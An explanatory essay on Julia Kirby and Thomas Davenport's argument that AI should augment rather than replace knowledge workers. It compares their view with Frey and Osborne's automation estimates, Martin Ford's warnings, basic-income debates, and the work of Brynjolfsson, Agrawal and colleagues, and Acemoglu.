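# Julia Kirby on augmentation over automation in the debate about AI and jobs

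## What did Kirby and Davenport mean by augmentation, and why did they expect it to protect jobs?

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs, augmentation means using a machine to help a person do more, better or different work, while automation means using a machine to do a task that a person did before. Julia Kirby, an editor, and Thomas Davenport, a professor of information technology and management at Babson College in Massachusetts, based their argument about employment on this distinction. In *Beyond Automation*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Davenport and Kirby (2015) urged employers to use smart machines to extend human work instead of replacing it, and advised professionals on how to stay employable once the machines arrived. Their book *Only Humans Need Apply* followed in 2016.

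Davenport and Kirby wrote at a time of alarm about automation. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of being automated. The article opens with Yuh-Mei Hutt, who runs a lighting manufacturer in Florida. After hearing of the Oxford research, she wrote that it had changed her view of her children's future. Davenport and Kirby thought she was right to worry, but they wanted to ask what people could newly achieve with better machines to help them, rather than the usual question of which human tasks machines would do next.

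Kirby worked for consulting and computer-services firms from 1984 to 2000, then edited at *Harvard Business Review* until 2016, when she moved to Harvard University Press, according to the European Forum Alpbach's profile *Julia Kirby*. She has discussed the book on her own, for instance in the podcast interview *The end of humans* (2016). In *The Human Imperative* (2021), she and Richard Straub, the founder of the Peter Drucker Society Europe, asked what organizations risk when they move away from human judgment. But the case for augmentation is joint work with Davenport, and nobody can tell from the texts which parts of it are hers.

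### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Davenport and Kirby divide the history of automation into three eras, which Electronic Design's *Consider robots your team members in a relay race* summarizes. In its summary, machines took on dirty and dangerous jobs in the nineteenth century and dull service and clerical routines in the twentieth, and now they have begun to make decisions, often better and faster than people can. The jobs at risk in the third era are those of knowledge workers. Davenport and Kirby define knowledge work loosely as work that is more mental than manual, involves consequential decisions and has traditionally required a college education. People moved into it as machines took over other work. A clerk's child could train as an accountant, for example, but there is no obvious higher kind of work for accountants to move into. Davenport's (2016) lecture slides, which share the title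 of the book *Only Humans Need Apply*, list ten professions with tasks that machines could do, including law, radiology and architecture.

In *Joint Effort*, an extract from the book, Davenport and Kirby argue that machines take over tasks rather than whole jobs. Every job is a mix of tasks, they write, and includes some that a machine could do. Their example is the executive director of the Pantone Color Institute, who judges that designers will embrace "marsala" as the color of 2015. They held that no machine would ever make that call. But much of such a person's day goes to simpler tasks, which machines can take over one at a time. As a result, employers ease people out gradually, and hardly anyone is replaced by a computer all at once.

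Workers who keep their jobs tend not to mind when software takes over some of their tasks. Lawyers hated "discovery", which meant sifting documents and transcripts for evidence, and few of them objected when software began to do much of it. *Learning to Work with Our Increasingly Smart Machines* (2016), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, quotes a passage from the book in which Kirby and Davenport add that most customers do not object either, since automation lowers prices and often improves the service. Automation by small steps therefore meets little resistance, so any protection for jobs has to come from something other than objections by workers or customers.

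### Subtracting from a job or deepening it

For Davenport and Kirby, an employer who pursues automation starts from what people do in a job and subtracts from it. Once someone can write a task down as rules, the employer gives it to a computer and saves the wages. They object that this keeps managers thinking within the limits of the work as it already exists. An employer who pursues augmentation also starts from what people do now, but asks how machines could leave that work "deepened rather than diminished".

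Kirby and Davenport used the example of Camille Nicita, the chief executive of Gongos, a consumer-research company near Detroit. Software threatened her line of business because it could analyze large data sets and find patterns in buying behavior without her staff. She expected her staff to go further by explaining to clients why customers behaved as they did and turning the findings into a story that could guide a decision.

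These definitions separate two aims, and the same technology can serve either. A law firm that buys discovery software has automated if it dismisses two associates, but augmented if it keeps them and has them work on strategy. Because the technology alone doesn't determine the outcome, the argument has to be about what employers will choose and why. Davenport and Kirby also insist that the support is mutual, with the machine making the person more capable and the person checking and improving the machine's work.

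### Why employers would keep the people

Kirby and Davenport argue that some human work can't be codified, or written down as rules for a computer to follow, and that better machines make this work more valuable. They also argue that people and machines together do better than either alone, and that firms prosper more through innovation than through low costs, so employers will come to want the combination.

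David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, supplied the reasoning about codification and value. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he points out that a programmer has to understand and spell out every step of a task before a computer can do it. This is easy for multiplication or a payroll, but very hard for developing a hypothesis or even organizing a closet, which people do using tacit knowledge they cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the point in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell.

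Autor also recognized that computer scientists were getting around this obstacle by building machines that learn from human examples, inferring the rules that people apply but cannot state. Such machines need no written procedure, so where they work well, doing work that people cannot codify no longer protects workers from automation.

Davenport and Kirby thought that danger was fairly distant. In *Just How Smart Are Smart Machines?*, a spring 2016 article included in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategies for AI and Cognitive Tools* (2017), they sorted technologies in a grid by type of task and by how independently the machine performs it. For administrative work on a computer, such as processing an insurance claim, they listed software that follows fixed rules, and marked systems that learn and grasp context as "not yet". They reported that even the most optimistic experts put general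 machine intelligence three to four decades away. They expected people to keep an edge in interpreting unstructured material, such as the meaning of a poem or whether a picture shows a good neighborhood. This part of their argument has aged faster than any other, because general-purpose models now routinely handle poems and pictures, and AI agents fit the category they marked "not yet".

The claim about value does not depend on that forecast. In the sentence that Davenport and Kirby quote from him, Autor writes that tasks "that cannot be substituted by computerization are generally complemented by it". Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, explains the mechanism with the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, which takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, production succeeds only if every step succeeds. If the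 steps fail independently, the chance of success is the reliabilities of all the steps multiplied together:

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a person does the last step of a ten-step process. If each of the other nine steps works 90 percent of the time, all nine succeed in about 39 percent of cases, and raising the person's reliability from 80 to 90 percent adds roughly 4 percentage points to the success rate of the whole process. If machines raise the reliability of each of those nine steps to 99 percent, the same improvement in the person adds about 9 points, which makes a careful worker at the last step more valuable than before.

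That result concerns the value of a task, and Autor sets out further conditions that must hold for a worker to benefit. The worker must be able to do the task that became more valuable. A laborer who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will see wages fall. The skill must also be reasonably scarce. Autor cites research on real estate brokers which found that, when house prices rose, so many people entered the trade that the average broker earned no more than before. Davenport and Kirby quote the general rule in their article without these conditions, though much of their advice to workers is in effect an attempt to meet the first.

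The stock example for the claim that a person and a machine together beat either alone was freestyle chess, in which players may consult computer programs. According to Davenport's slides, the team does better because the human can choose among the moves the computer recommends and knows where each program is strong or weak. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so it is weak evidence for a claim about lawyers and financial advisers. *Beyond Automation* offers cases and conversations with professionals, but no measurements. Researchers have since tested human–machine teams directly.

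Davenport and Kirby argue that employers have reason to keep paying people they could replace, because the advantage from saving their salaries does not last. Their 2015 blog post, *Humans, How Do You Rate?*, gives the example of airlines, where software for seat pricing and crew scheduling gave its first users a brief lead and then became standard across the industry. Competitors can buy the same software but cannot easily copy a good workforce, which is how Davenport and Kirby explain the success of Southwest Airlines. They argue that treating people and machines as interchangeable makes sense only if tomorrow's tasks will be the same as today's. Their small-scale example is Hutt's company, Golden Lighting. Automation made its operations far more efficient, and profit then depended more than ever on designers who could follow interior fashions and salespeople who got on well with retail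 buyers.

I would be easy to accept this for Golden Lighting and doubt it for a call center.

*(Correction: the sentence just above should read "It is easy to accept this for Golden Lighting and to doubt it for a call center.")*

Kirby and Davenport's own evidence gives reason for this doubt. Their MIT Sloan Management Review article cites a case study of Telefónica O2, a British mobile carrier that automated more than 160 process areas with software and earned a three-year return of between 650 and 800 percent. A return that high is enough reason for a manager to automate, whether or not the lead over competitors lasts, and once competitors have cut their costs, a firm can hardly avoid doing the same.

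In support of their view, Kirby and Davenport cited managers they had talked to, who expected computers to augment knowledge workers and not to displace them soon. They also cited Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer. Its founder said in 2011 that he would install a million robots within three years to replace a million workers, but for the new iPhones of 2015 the company planned to hire more than 100,000 people and install about 10,000 robots. However, Foxconn kept hiring because robots could not yet do the work, so its hiring is not evidence that it preferred people.

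### Five steps for the worker

Davenport and Kirby ask workers to suppose that software will soon do most of the hard mental work in a job, and will make everyday decisions at least as well as 90 percent of the people who now hold it. They see five ways to remain employed even then, and the book gives each a chapter. Three earlier chapters cover the threat, the technology and the idea of augmentation, and two later ones cover what managers and society should do.

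Stepping up means leaving the analysis to machines and taking on larger questions. Berg, a drug-discovery company in Massachusetts, runs instruments around the clock that draw trillions of data points from blood and tissue, and its computers search the data for promising molecules. The company still employs a hundred biochemists, who investigate whether the computers' hypotheses hold.

This course usually takes a long education, and Davenport and Kirby concede that it may be open to "only a small minority of the labor force". Kirby returned to the problem in a 2017 piece with Straub, *Meaningful Work Should Not Be a Privilege of the Elite*. They argued that everyone is capable of creative thought and that managers should redesign work so that more people help solve problems. They also warned that smart machines, at their worst, could marginalize human contributions.

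Stepping aside means relying on strengths other than calculation, such as taste, humor or empathy. Senior lawyers, for example, already spend much of their energy winning business and counseling clients, and they will have more time for both if machines digest the documents. This is an easy case because it concerns people at the top of the firm, while junior lawyers do the document work that machines would take over.

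People who step in monitor the machine's decisions and correct them. In 2014, for example, an automated system rejected an application from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to refinance his mortgage. The software treated his recent departure from a steady government job as a risk, although he had signed a book contract worth more than a million dollars. A person with a little context would have caught the mistake.

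A worker can also step narrowly, into a specialty too small for automation to be profitable. Gary Joyal brokers sales of Dunkin' Donuts franchises, and has used his knowledge of the owners and their families to help arrange half a billion dollars' worth of deals. Davenport and Kirby grant that software could probably hold that knowledge, but nobody would earn enough from writing it. His job therefore becomes less safe as software gets cheaper to write.

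The remaining option, stepping forward, means building the next machines. At the E. & J. Gallo Winery, Nick Dokoozlian, a plant physiologist, worked with Hendrik Hamann, a physicist at IBM, on a system to give each grapevine the care it needs. Kirby and Davenport acknowledged that machines might someday do a lot of software development too, but cited Bill Gates's remark that programming was "safe for now".

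In his slides, Davenport applies all five to one occupation, insurance underwriting. Some underwriters would adjust the automated rules, and others would oversee whole portfolios of risk, talk to agents and customers, specialize in insuring businesses such as dry cleaners, or help build new systems. This is a plausible account of how the work might change, but it leaves open how many underwriters an insurer would need.

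### Nine people for the work of ten

The book does contain a sum that bears on numbers. If machines can do 10 percent of a job, Davenport and Kirby write in the extract, the job does not go away, but nine people can now do what used to be the work of ten. Let N₀ be the number of workers at the start, a the share of their work that machines take over, and g the growth in the output that customers want. The number of workers the employer then needs is

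N = N₀ × (1 − a) × (1 + g)

If a is 0.1 and demand doesn't grow, ten workers become nine. To keep all ten, 1 + g must equal 1/0.9, so demand has to rise by about 11 percent. The growth needed rises faster than the share of work that machines take. In Davenport's slides, eight lawyers do the work of ten, so demand would have to rise by 25 percent to keep all ten. If machines did half the work, demand would have to double.

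Lower prices can bring some of that growth. Suppose wages are the firm's only cost, the machine is free, and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers. The price then falls by 10 percent, and the firm can keep the same number of workers if sales rise by roughly the same percentage. If wages are only half of the cost, the price falls by 5 percent, so customers have to respond about twice as strongly to a given price cut to keep headcount the same.

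With augmentation, the ten instead keep their jobs and spend the freed tenth of their time on something new. But somebody has to pay for the new work. Nicita's clients, for instance, must want the deeper explanation enough to buy it. Davenport and Kirby themselves warn near the start of *Beyond Automation* that the ills of joblessness will grow unless people find as many tasks to give to humans as they take away.

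Demand has kept up with productivity in some industries and fallen behind in others. Autor uses figures from the economist James Bessen on American bank tellers. Cash machines helped cut the number of tellers per branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, but they also made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent, helped by deregulation. Offsetting a one-third cut takes a 50 percent rise in branches, so the two changes nearly canceled out. Over the longer period from 1980 to 2010, teller employment edged up from 500,000 to about 550,000 but fell as a share of all jobs. In farming, demand fell behind as productivity soared. Households spent a smaller share of their income on food, and agriculture's share of the US workforce dropped from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. Most of the people who would once have farmed found work elsewhere,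 though that is less reassuring for an individual farmhand than for the economy as a whole.

Davenport and Kirby expected some people to lose jobs. Davenport thought the losses would come slowly and "on the margins", and that productivity gains would pay for retraining if society wanted it. *Take This Job and Automate It*, a blog post the two wrote in June 2016, went further about compliance staff, who check that a company obeys regulations. Their work involves so many rules and records that machines would take over many of their tasks, and Kirby and Davenport wrote that there would "undoubtedly be layoffs". They still insisted that employers should not adopt the technology to make do with fewer people.

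They nevertheless welcomed the change because it would free educated people for more valuable projects, which they called a chance to augment human work "on an epic scale". "Augment" has a broader meaning here than in *Beyond Automation*, where Nicita's analysts keep their jobs and do them better. A compliance officer who loses a job to software gains from augmentation only if another employer offers a better one.

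## How did their view differ from the warnings of Frey and Osborne and of Martin Ford?

Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47 percent was about whole occupations, whereas Davenport and Kirby expected machines to take over jobs one task at a time. Davenport and Kirby shared the worry about knowledge workers, but complained that both pessimists and optimists offered workers no course of action. Martin Ford, a software developer, published a darker warning in 2015. He doubted that the economy would keep creating enough jobs for the people machines replaced.

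### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Economists had usually expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, which follow set procedures, but not in non-routine ones. Frey and Osborne (2013) argued in *The Future of Employment* that machine learning had made this distinction out of date. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had found it hard to imagine a set of rules for turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne concluded that computers could take over almost any task for which enough data existed, unless it involved one of three "engineering bottlenecks".

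The first bottleneck was perception and manipulation, such as recognizing and handling irregular objects in a cluttered home. The second was creative intelligence, because it was harder to tell a computer what people would find valuable than to have it produce something new. The third was social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others.

To quantify which occupations could be automated, Frey and Osborne met a group of machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford. They read descriptions of occupations in O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors, and asked whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks of each one, given enough data. They scored only the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, giving a 1 for yes and a 0 for no. Accountants, taxi drivers and loan officers got a 1, while surgeons, lawyers and waiters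 got a 0.

Some of these labels conflict with what Davenport and Kirby later expected. Insurance underwriters got a 1, although Davenport saw five ways for them to stay employed. Compliance officers got a 0, but Davenport and Kirby predicted layoffs among them.

Frey and Osborne then extended the labels to the rest of the 702 occupations in their data. They picked nine O\*NET scores to represent the bottlenecks, among them manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a statistical classifier to predict the label from the scores. For each occupation the classifier calculates a number f, which is higher the more automatable the occupation seems, and converts it into a probability:

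P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of 2 gives about 0.88. The classifier was a Gaussian process, which does not fix in advance how f depends on the nine scores. It can fit a relationship in which, for instance, originality matters only in occupations that need little dexterity.

Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the 70 occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the two correctly about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine scores, but not that they were right, because the test compared the classifier only with the same set of opinions used to train it.

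Finally, Frey and Osborne called an occupation "high risk" if its probability was at least 0.7. These occupations accounted for 47 percent of US employment in 2010. Another 33 percent was in occupations with a probability below 0.3, and 19 percent was in between. They counted either all of an occupation's workers as high risk or none of them, so the total depends heavily on the cutoff. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, calculated that a cutoff of 0.5 would have given 64 percent, and a cutoff of 0.9 only 31 percent.

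The 47 percent is therefore an estimate of the share of people working in occupations that machines could technically take over, not a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne wrote that these occupations were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They considered only jobs that existed in 2010 and did not try to predict how employment in each occupation would change. They also noted that automating some tasks would often free people for others, which is close to what Davenport and Kirby believed. But they encouraged the more alarming reading by writing that computers were likely to replace workers in the high-probability occupations "relatively soon".

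Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, thought the labels were the weakest part of the method. Accountants and auditors, for example, interview staff and advise managers, and it is hard to see why experts would have judged all of that automatable in 2013. The probabilities also tend to rise with the manual dexterity an occupation requires, although Frey and Osborne had called dexterity an obstacle to automation. Coelli and Borland suggest this is probably because manual jobs tend to score low on the creative and social measures.

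### Why a task-based estimate came out at 9 percent

The best-known challenge came from three economists in Germany who applied the idea that machines replace tasks rather than occupations. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used a survey in which workers reported what they did at work. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation varied with those tasks and with characteristics such as education, then predicted a probability for each worker. With the same cutoff of 0.7, they found that 9 percent of US workers were at high risk. The average across 21 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was also 9 percent, with national figures ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

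Arntz and her co-authors attributed the difference to the variety of work within an occupation. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only 24 percent of these clerks could do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92 percent, but only 4 percent of them worked with neither.

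If this explanation is right, it supports Davenport and Kirby's account of jobs as bundles of tasks, but Coelli and Borland doubted that it was right. The survey sorts workers into only 39 broad groups of occupations, so it captures little of the difference between occupations in the same group. When a group mixes occupations near 0.95 with others near 0.1, the predictions for its members move toward the middle and fewer pass 0.7. Coelli and Borland thought this lack of detail accounted for most of the gap between 47 and 9 percent. Any mistakes in the original 70 labels also affect the lower estimate, because Arntz and her co-authors started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

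A task that is hard to automate may not protect a job, since an employer can sometimes reorganize the work to avoid that task. Frey and Osborne pointed out that self-service technology had replaced cashiers even though the job involved face-to-face contact. Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, got around the difficulty of robot vision by putting bar-code stickers on the floor.

### What happened to the high-risk jobs

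Coelli and Borland also compared the probabilities with the change in employment in 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in high-risk occupations and about 10.9 percent in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The relationship was clearer when they used the probabilities themselves instead of the cutoff, with growth 6.6 percentage points lower at a probability of 1 than at a probability of 0.

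But most of that relationship disappeared once they accounted for whether an occupation was routine and whether it was manual or mental. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, while the other broad groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. The older distinction between routine and non-routine work therefore predicted employment at least as well as Frey and Osborne's scores. One of the scores' worst errors was rating personal care aides as high-risk, since employment in that occupation grew from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

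The OECD reported a wider gap in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). Across 38 occupations in 21 countries, employment grew between 2012 and 2019 by 6 percent in the riskier half of the occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. Countries with a higher average risk did not have slower job growth, which could mean that productivity gains created jobs elsewhere in the economy. The OECD used its own later risk scores, which put 14 percent of jobs at high risk, so this was not a direct test of Frey and Osborne's estimates. The averages also weight small and large occupations equally. There were exceptions here too, such as food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk and the second-fastest growth.

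Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) applied Frey and Osborne's scores to a more recent period in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between 2019 and 2024, employment fell by an average of 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones. These figures cover only 70 of the 702 occupations, which the researchers chose from lists of the jobs where generative AI was most and least applicable. The averages are again unweighted, so a single small occupation can change them noticeably. Employment of models rose by 131 percent, and without models the average fall in high-risk occupations would be about 6 percent. The period also includes the pandemic, and the comparison cannot separate its effects from those of automation.

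Frey and Osborne's scores thus contain some information about which occupations will grow more slowly, but these comparisons show nothing like the loss of half of all jobs. However, their longer horizon of two decades runs until 2033, and the bottlenecks to automation have eased since they wrote. Broady and colleagues describe robots that recover after dropping an object, and language models that scored 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence where people averaged 56 percent. They also cite an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as jokes by humans. Davenport and Kirby had named humor and empathy among the strengths people could rely on when they stepped aside from machines, so this progress weakens their advice as well as the case for calling an occupation low-risk.

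### Ford's case that machines become workers

Economists often answer fears about automation by pointing to the history of farming. Ford did not think this history could settle the matter, because the outcome depends on what the next machines can do. Selinger (2015), in *Bursting the Optimistic Technology Bubble*, quotes Ford's claim that "machines themselves are turning into workers". A better tool usually makes its user more valuable, but a machine that can do the whole job competes with that person. Autor's argument that automation raises the value of the remaining human tasks applies only if people still have some tasks to do.

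Ford thought that educated workers were exposed to automation too. In *Rise of the Robots*, Ford (2015) begins the chapter on white-collar work with a newspaper-style report of a baseball game, written by a program called StatsMonkey. Its developers at Northwestern University later founded Narrative Science, whose software produced a news story roughly every thirty seconds and could also write business reports. Writing had seemed one of the tasks least likely to be automated. Frey and Osborne found that the risk was lower in occupations with higher pay and more education, but Ford argued that knowledge work might often be more vulnerable than low-skill manual work, because software can replace it without a robot to handle objects.

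He also described how the replacement might happen. Companies record their employees' emails, database searches and sometimes every keystroke, and an algorithm can learn from that record much as a new employee would learn from a predecessor's files. This is a serious problem for the idea that augmentation can be a lasting source of jobs. Workers who "step in" to correct a machine's decisions, in Davenport and Kirby's sense, also leave a record of its mistakes. Developers can use an underwriter's corrections, for example, to train the next version of the underwriting software.

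The same reasoning applies to the mixed teams of people and computers in freestyle chess. The human partner contributes only as long as the programs have weaknesses that a person can spot, so a team's success in one year is no evidence that the partnership will still be worth having after the programs improve. Davenport and Kirby could reply that a worker who corrects a machine today can move on to another role. That reply holds only if new roles appear at least as fast as machines learn the old ones, and chess offers few new roles.

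Ford expected health care to be an exception, holding up well where staff deal with patients in person, though not in specialties such as radiology. But according to the World Economic Forum's *Will we see a ‘rise of the robots’?* (2015), he told an interviewer that no one could say for certain that any job would be safe 50 years or more ahead.

Ford argued on economic grounds that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its staff saves their wages, but if many firms do so, their customers have less to spend. He believed that wages had already stopped rising with productivity. He wrote that a typical production or nonsupervisory worker earned about 13 percent less in real terms in 2013 than in 1973, while productivity had risen by 107 percent.

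This affects the calculation in which nine people do the work of ten, because if lost wages cut demand by 5 percent, the employer needs only about 8.6 people. But the money saved on wages goes to owners as profit or to customers as lower prices, so total demand falls only if they spend less of it than the workers would have. Ford proposed a guaranteed income for everyone, which would keep people spending, protect them if they lost their jobs, and encourage them to take risks such as starting a business.

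### Guaranteed jobs or a basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work, and a job guarantee is a public promise of paid work for anyone who wants it. Davenport and Kirby (2016), in *What Governments Can Do When Robots Take Our Jobs*, preferred guaranteed jobs. They thought productivity gains would let society afford either policy, so cost was not their objection to a basic income. They were also open to testing it, and praised the Dutch city of Utrecht for planning to compare welfare recipients who received money unconditionally with others who had to follow rules.

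Their main reason was that work gives people meaning as well as money. They cited studies finding that unemployed people were less happy than people with jobs, and that money helped them less than returning to work. They also doubted that people without jobs would take up painting, because time-use surveys suggest that they mostly sleep more, watch more television and browse the internet.

Their other reason was that separating income from work makes sense only if one has given up on widespread, well-paid employment, and they had not. In *Automation, Jobs, & the Future of Work (and Income)* (2016), a podcast interview with Sonal Chokshi of the venture capital firm a16z, Davenport and Kirby argued that bringing basic income into the discussion of automation was unnecessary, depressing and even damaging. They wanted governments to pay for art, as the United States did during the Depression,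 and for community work that volunteers now do. Above all, they wanted public jobs to teach people to work with smart machines.

Kate McFarland, a supporter of basic income, answered Davenport and Kirby in two articles for Basic Income News. She argued that unemployed people may be unhappy partly because others look down on them, and that this stigma could fade if everyone received the same payment. She cited a study in which unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives on reaching retirement age, while people with jobs did not. The unemployed people still had no jobs, but nobody expected them to work anymore. This is a good objection to Davenport and Kirby's use of the happiness studies. But most retired people have had careers, so their contentment may not show how a 30-year-old would feel after years without a job.

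McFarland also pointed out that a basic income does not stop anyone from working. A guaranteed-income experiment in Dauphin, Manitoba, showed little negative effect on employment. In her second article for Basic Income News, she added that a basic income would support people while they retrained, which is what Davenport and Kirby advise workers to do. She also noted that the magazine article they drew on for their point about sleep and television describes people who do creative work without wages and would gladly do more of it. These arguments show that the two policies are less opposed than Davenport and Kirby suggested. But McFarland conceded that a basic income guarantees nobody a job, and that unemployed people who want work might gain more from a job guarantee.

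McFarland accepted for the sake of argument that there would be enough jobs, so her reply does not settle what governments should do if Ford is right. Ford's point about demand does not either, because wages from a public job would give people money to spend just as a basic income would. The harder problem for a job guarantee is finding work worth doing.

Davenport and Kirby rejected make-work. They described a woman sweeping the street with a straw broom in front of a new Chinese skyscraper. She was doing a poor job of work that a machine could do well, and she was learning nothing from it. They contrasted her case with Finland, which offered grants and training to technology workers whom Nokia had laid off, and encouraged foreign companies to open offices and hire them. Finland helped these workers find or create jobs but did not guarantee them work, and they had skills that other employers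 wanted. If machines came to do most useful work better than people, a government that promised everyone a job would find it hard to avoid make-work.

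## Why do Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu think augmentation will not come about by itself?

Davenport and Kirby expected employers to adopt augmentation once they saw that cutting wages gave them no lasting advantage. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, shares their preference for augmentation and endorsed *Only Humans Need Apply* in 2016. But he argues that researchers, companies and governments all have reasons to automate more than is good for society. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, reaches a similar conclusion using a theory of how technology divides tasks between people and machines.

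### How imitation weakens workers

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a machine could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell their answers apart. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that imitation has been the goal of AI research ever since, and that this goal puts workers at risk.

In Brynjolfsson's terms, AI augments people when it lets them do things they never could before. People and machines are then complements, and the employer needs both. A machine that copies what people already do is a substitute, so an employer who thinks the worker's wage is too high can buy the machine instead.

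Brynjolfsson traces workers' loss of bargaining power to the ownership of knowledge. Someone who controls an asset that a company cannot do without can demand higher pay and a say in decisions. Most useful knowledge used to be such an asset, because it existed only in people's heads and no employer could own it. But a company can own, copy and sell any knowledge it puts into software. An underwriter whose judgment the insurer has captured in software may keep her job for a while, but she can no longer threaten to take that judgment elsewhere.

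A fully automated economy could still share its output with everyone, for instance through a basic income. But Brynjolfsson worries that people no longer needed for production would have little bargaining power if the owners of the technology later decided to give them less. Wealth would bring those owners political power, and the majority would have no way to improve its position. He calls this the Turing Trap. He compares it with free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers. Instead, the winners gained power and mostly did not compensate them.

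Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They produce nothing for an employer, yet politicians in democracies are usually afraid to cut their pensions. The trap therefore depends on concentrated wealth overriding votes, which is possible, but automation alone does not guarantee it.

### Why three groups prefer to automate

Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, executives and policymakers are all tempted by machines that imitate people. Copying a human skill is a convenient research goal because people already prove that it can be done, so a professor can assign it to a graduate student without inventing a new and achievable task. Yet he thinks it is often easier to build a machine with superhuman abilities in a new area than to match ordinary people at what they do every day. Machines can detect X-rays and scan billions of web pages, but they struggle to comfort a baby or pick the ripest blueberry.

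Labor is usually the largest item in an executive's budget. Replacing people one task at a time requires little change to the rest of the business, and managers can easily measure whether it worked. Finding new customers is harder. Many investors also favor companies that can grow without hiring.

Brynjolfsson agrees with Davenport and Kirby that augmentation creates more value in the end, but he points out that a firm does not receive all of that value. Nor does it bear all the harm of automation, since families and towns also suffer when people lose their jobs. A company may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible investments for each dollar it spends on machine learning, and the workers it trains can leave for a competitor. An executive who has read *Beyond Automation* and correctly calculates the firm's returns could therefore still automate more than is good for society.

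US taxes add to the imbalance. Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both owe corporate tax, but the first company and its workers also owe payroll and income taxes. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on income from work and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Owners can also put off paying tax on a gain until they sell, and their heirs may never pay it. He suggests removing the imbalance or even favoring wages, for example with a larger earned income tax credit, which supplements the pay of low earners.

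Brynjolfsson's best-known argument for building machines that do more than imitate people is a thought experiment. Suppose the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep and making pots to repairing carts and bleeding the sick. Labor productivity would have soared, and the Greeks could have lived at leisure. But they would still have lacked modern medicine and every other good not yet invented, and making clay pots free would have added only limited value. Brynjolfsson concludes that most of the value created since then came from new goods and services, and that these also created new work.

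The experiment shows that the gains from automating existing work are limited, but a company choosing software this year is far from that limit and may earn more by cutting costs than by inventing something. Automating farming also freed many of the people who went on to make the new goods, so automation was partly a means to what Brynjolfsson values more.

### When automating one person's skill helps another

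Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, doubt that researchers can help workers by aiming for augmentation. In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), they argue that a tool built to replace one person's skill can raise what many others can do. Taxi drivers in London typically spent three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Digital maps made that knowledge free, which hurt the drivers' wages but let almost anyone with a car do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber.

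Their model has two tasks, which production needs in equal amounts. The first takes a rare skill, while anyone can do the second. Before AI, firms hire only skilled workers, who do both. If AI takes over the first task, firms can hire everyone, and total wages in the industry become

W = 2α(1 − β)(1 − c)

Here α is the total number of workers per skilled worker, β is the fraction of output lost because one person no longer does both tasks, and c is the cost of the AI per unit of output. A wage of 1 equals a skilled worker's entire former output. If, for example, α is 3, β is 0.4 and c is 0.3, total wages are 2.52, or 0.84 for each of the three workers. If the two unskilled workers each earned 0.4 in other work before, their pay has more than doubled, but the skilled worker, who could earn up to 1 before, may now earn less. Acemoglu had used a version in which everyone is skilled, so α is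 1. Nobody then gains access to better work, and adopting the AI lowers wages from as much as 1 to 0.84.

Augmentation can also increase inequality. Agrawal and his co-authors count computers and the internet as augmentation because these technologies do things people cannot, but both mainly helped educated workers, and computers displaced clerks and bookkeepers. They think that whether a technology reduces inequality depends on whose skills it replaces and whose it makes more useful. They admit that the owners of AI might have enough market power to keep the gains.

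This is a strong objection to judging a tool by its designer's intentions. But it offers less reassurance, because the new opportunities may not last. Self-driving taxis are now replacing the drivers who were able to enter the trade because of digital maps.

### Displacement and new tasks

Acemoglu developed his account with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In *The revolution need not be automated* (2019), they observed that for centuries after the Industrial Revolution, automation did not hold back wages and employment. They attribute this to the balance between two kinds of technical change. Automation displaces labor by moving tasks from people to machines, while new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as the railway and clerical jobs of the nineteenth century, reinstate it.

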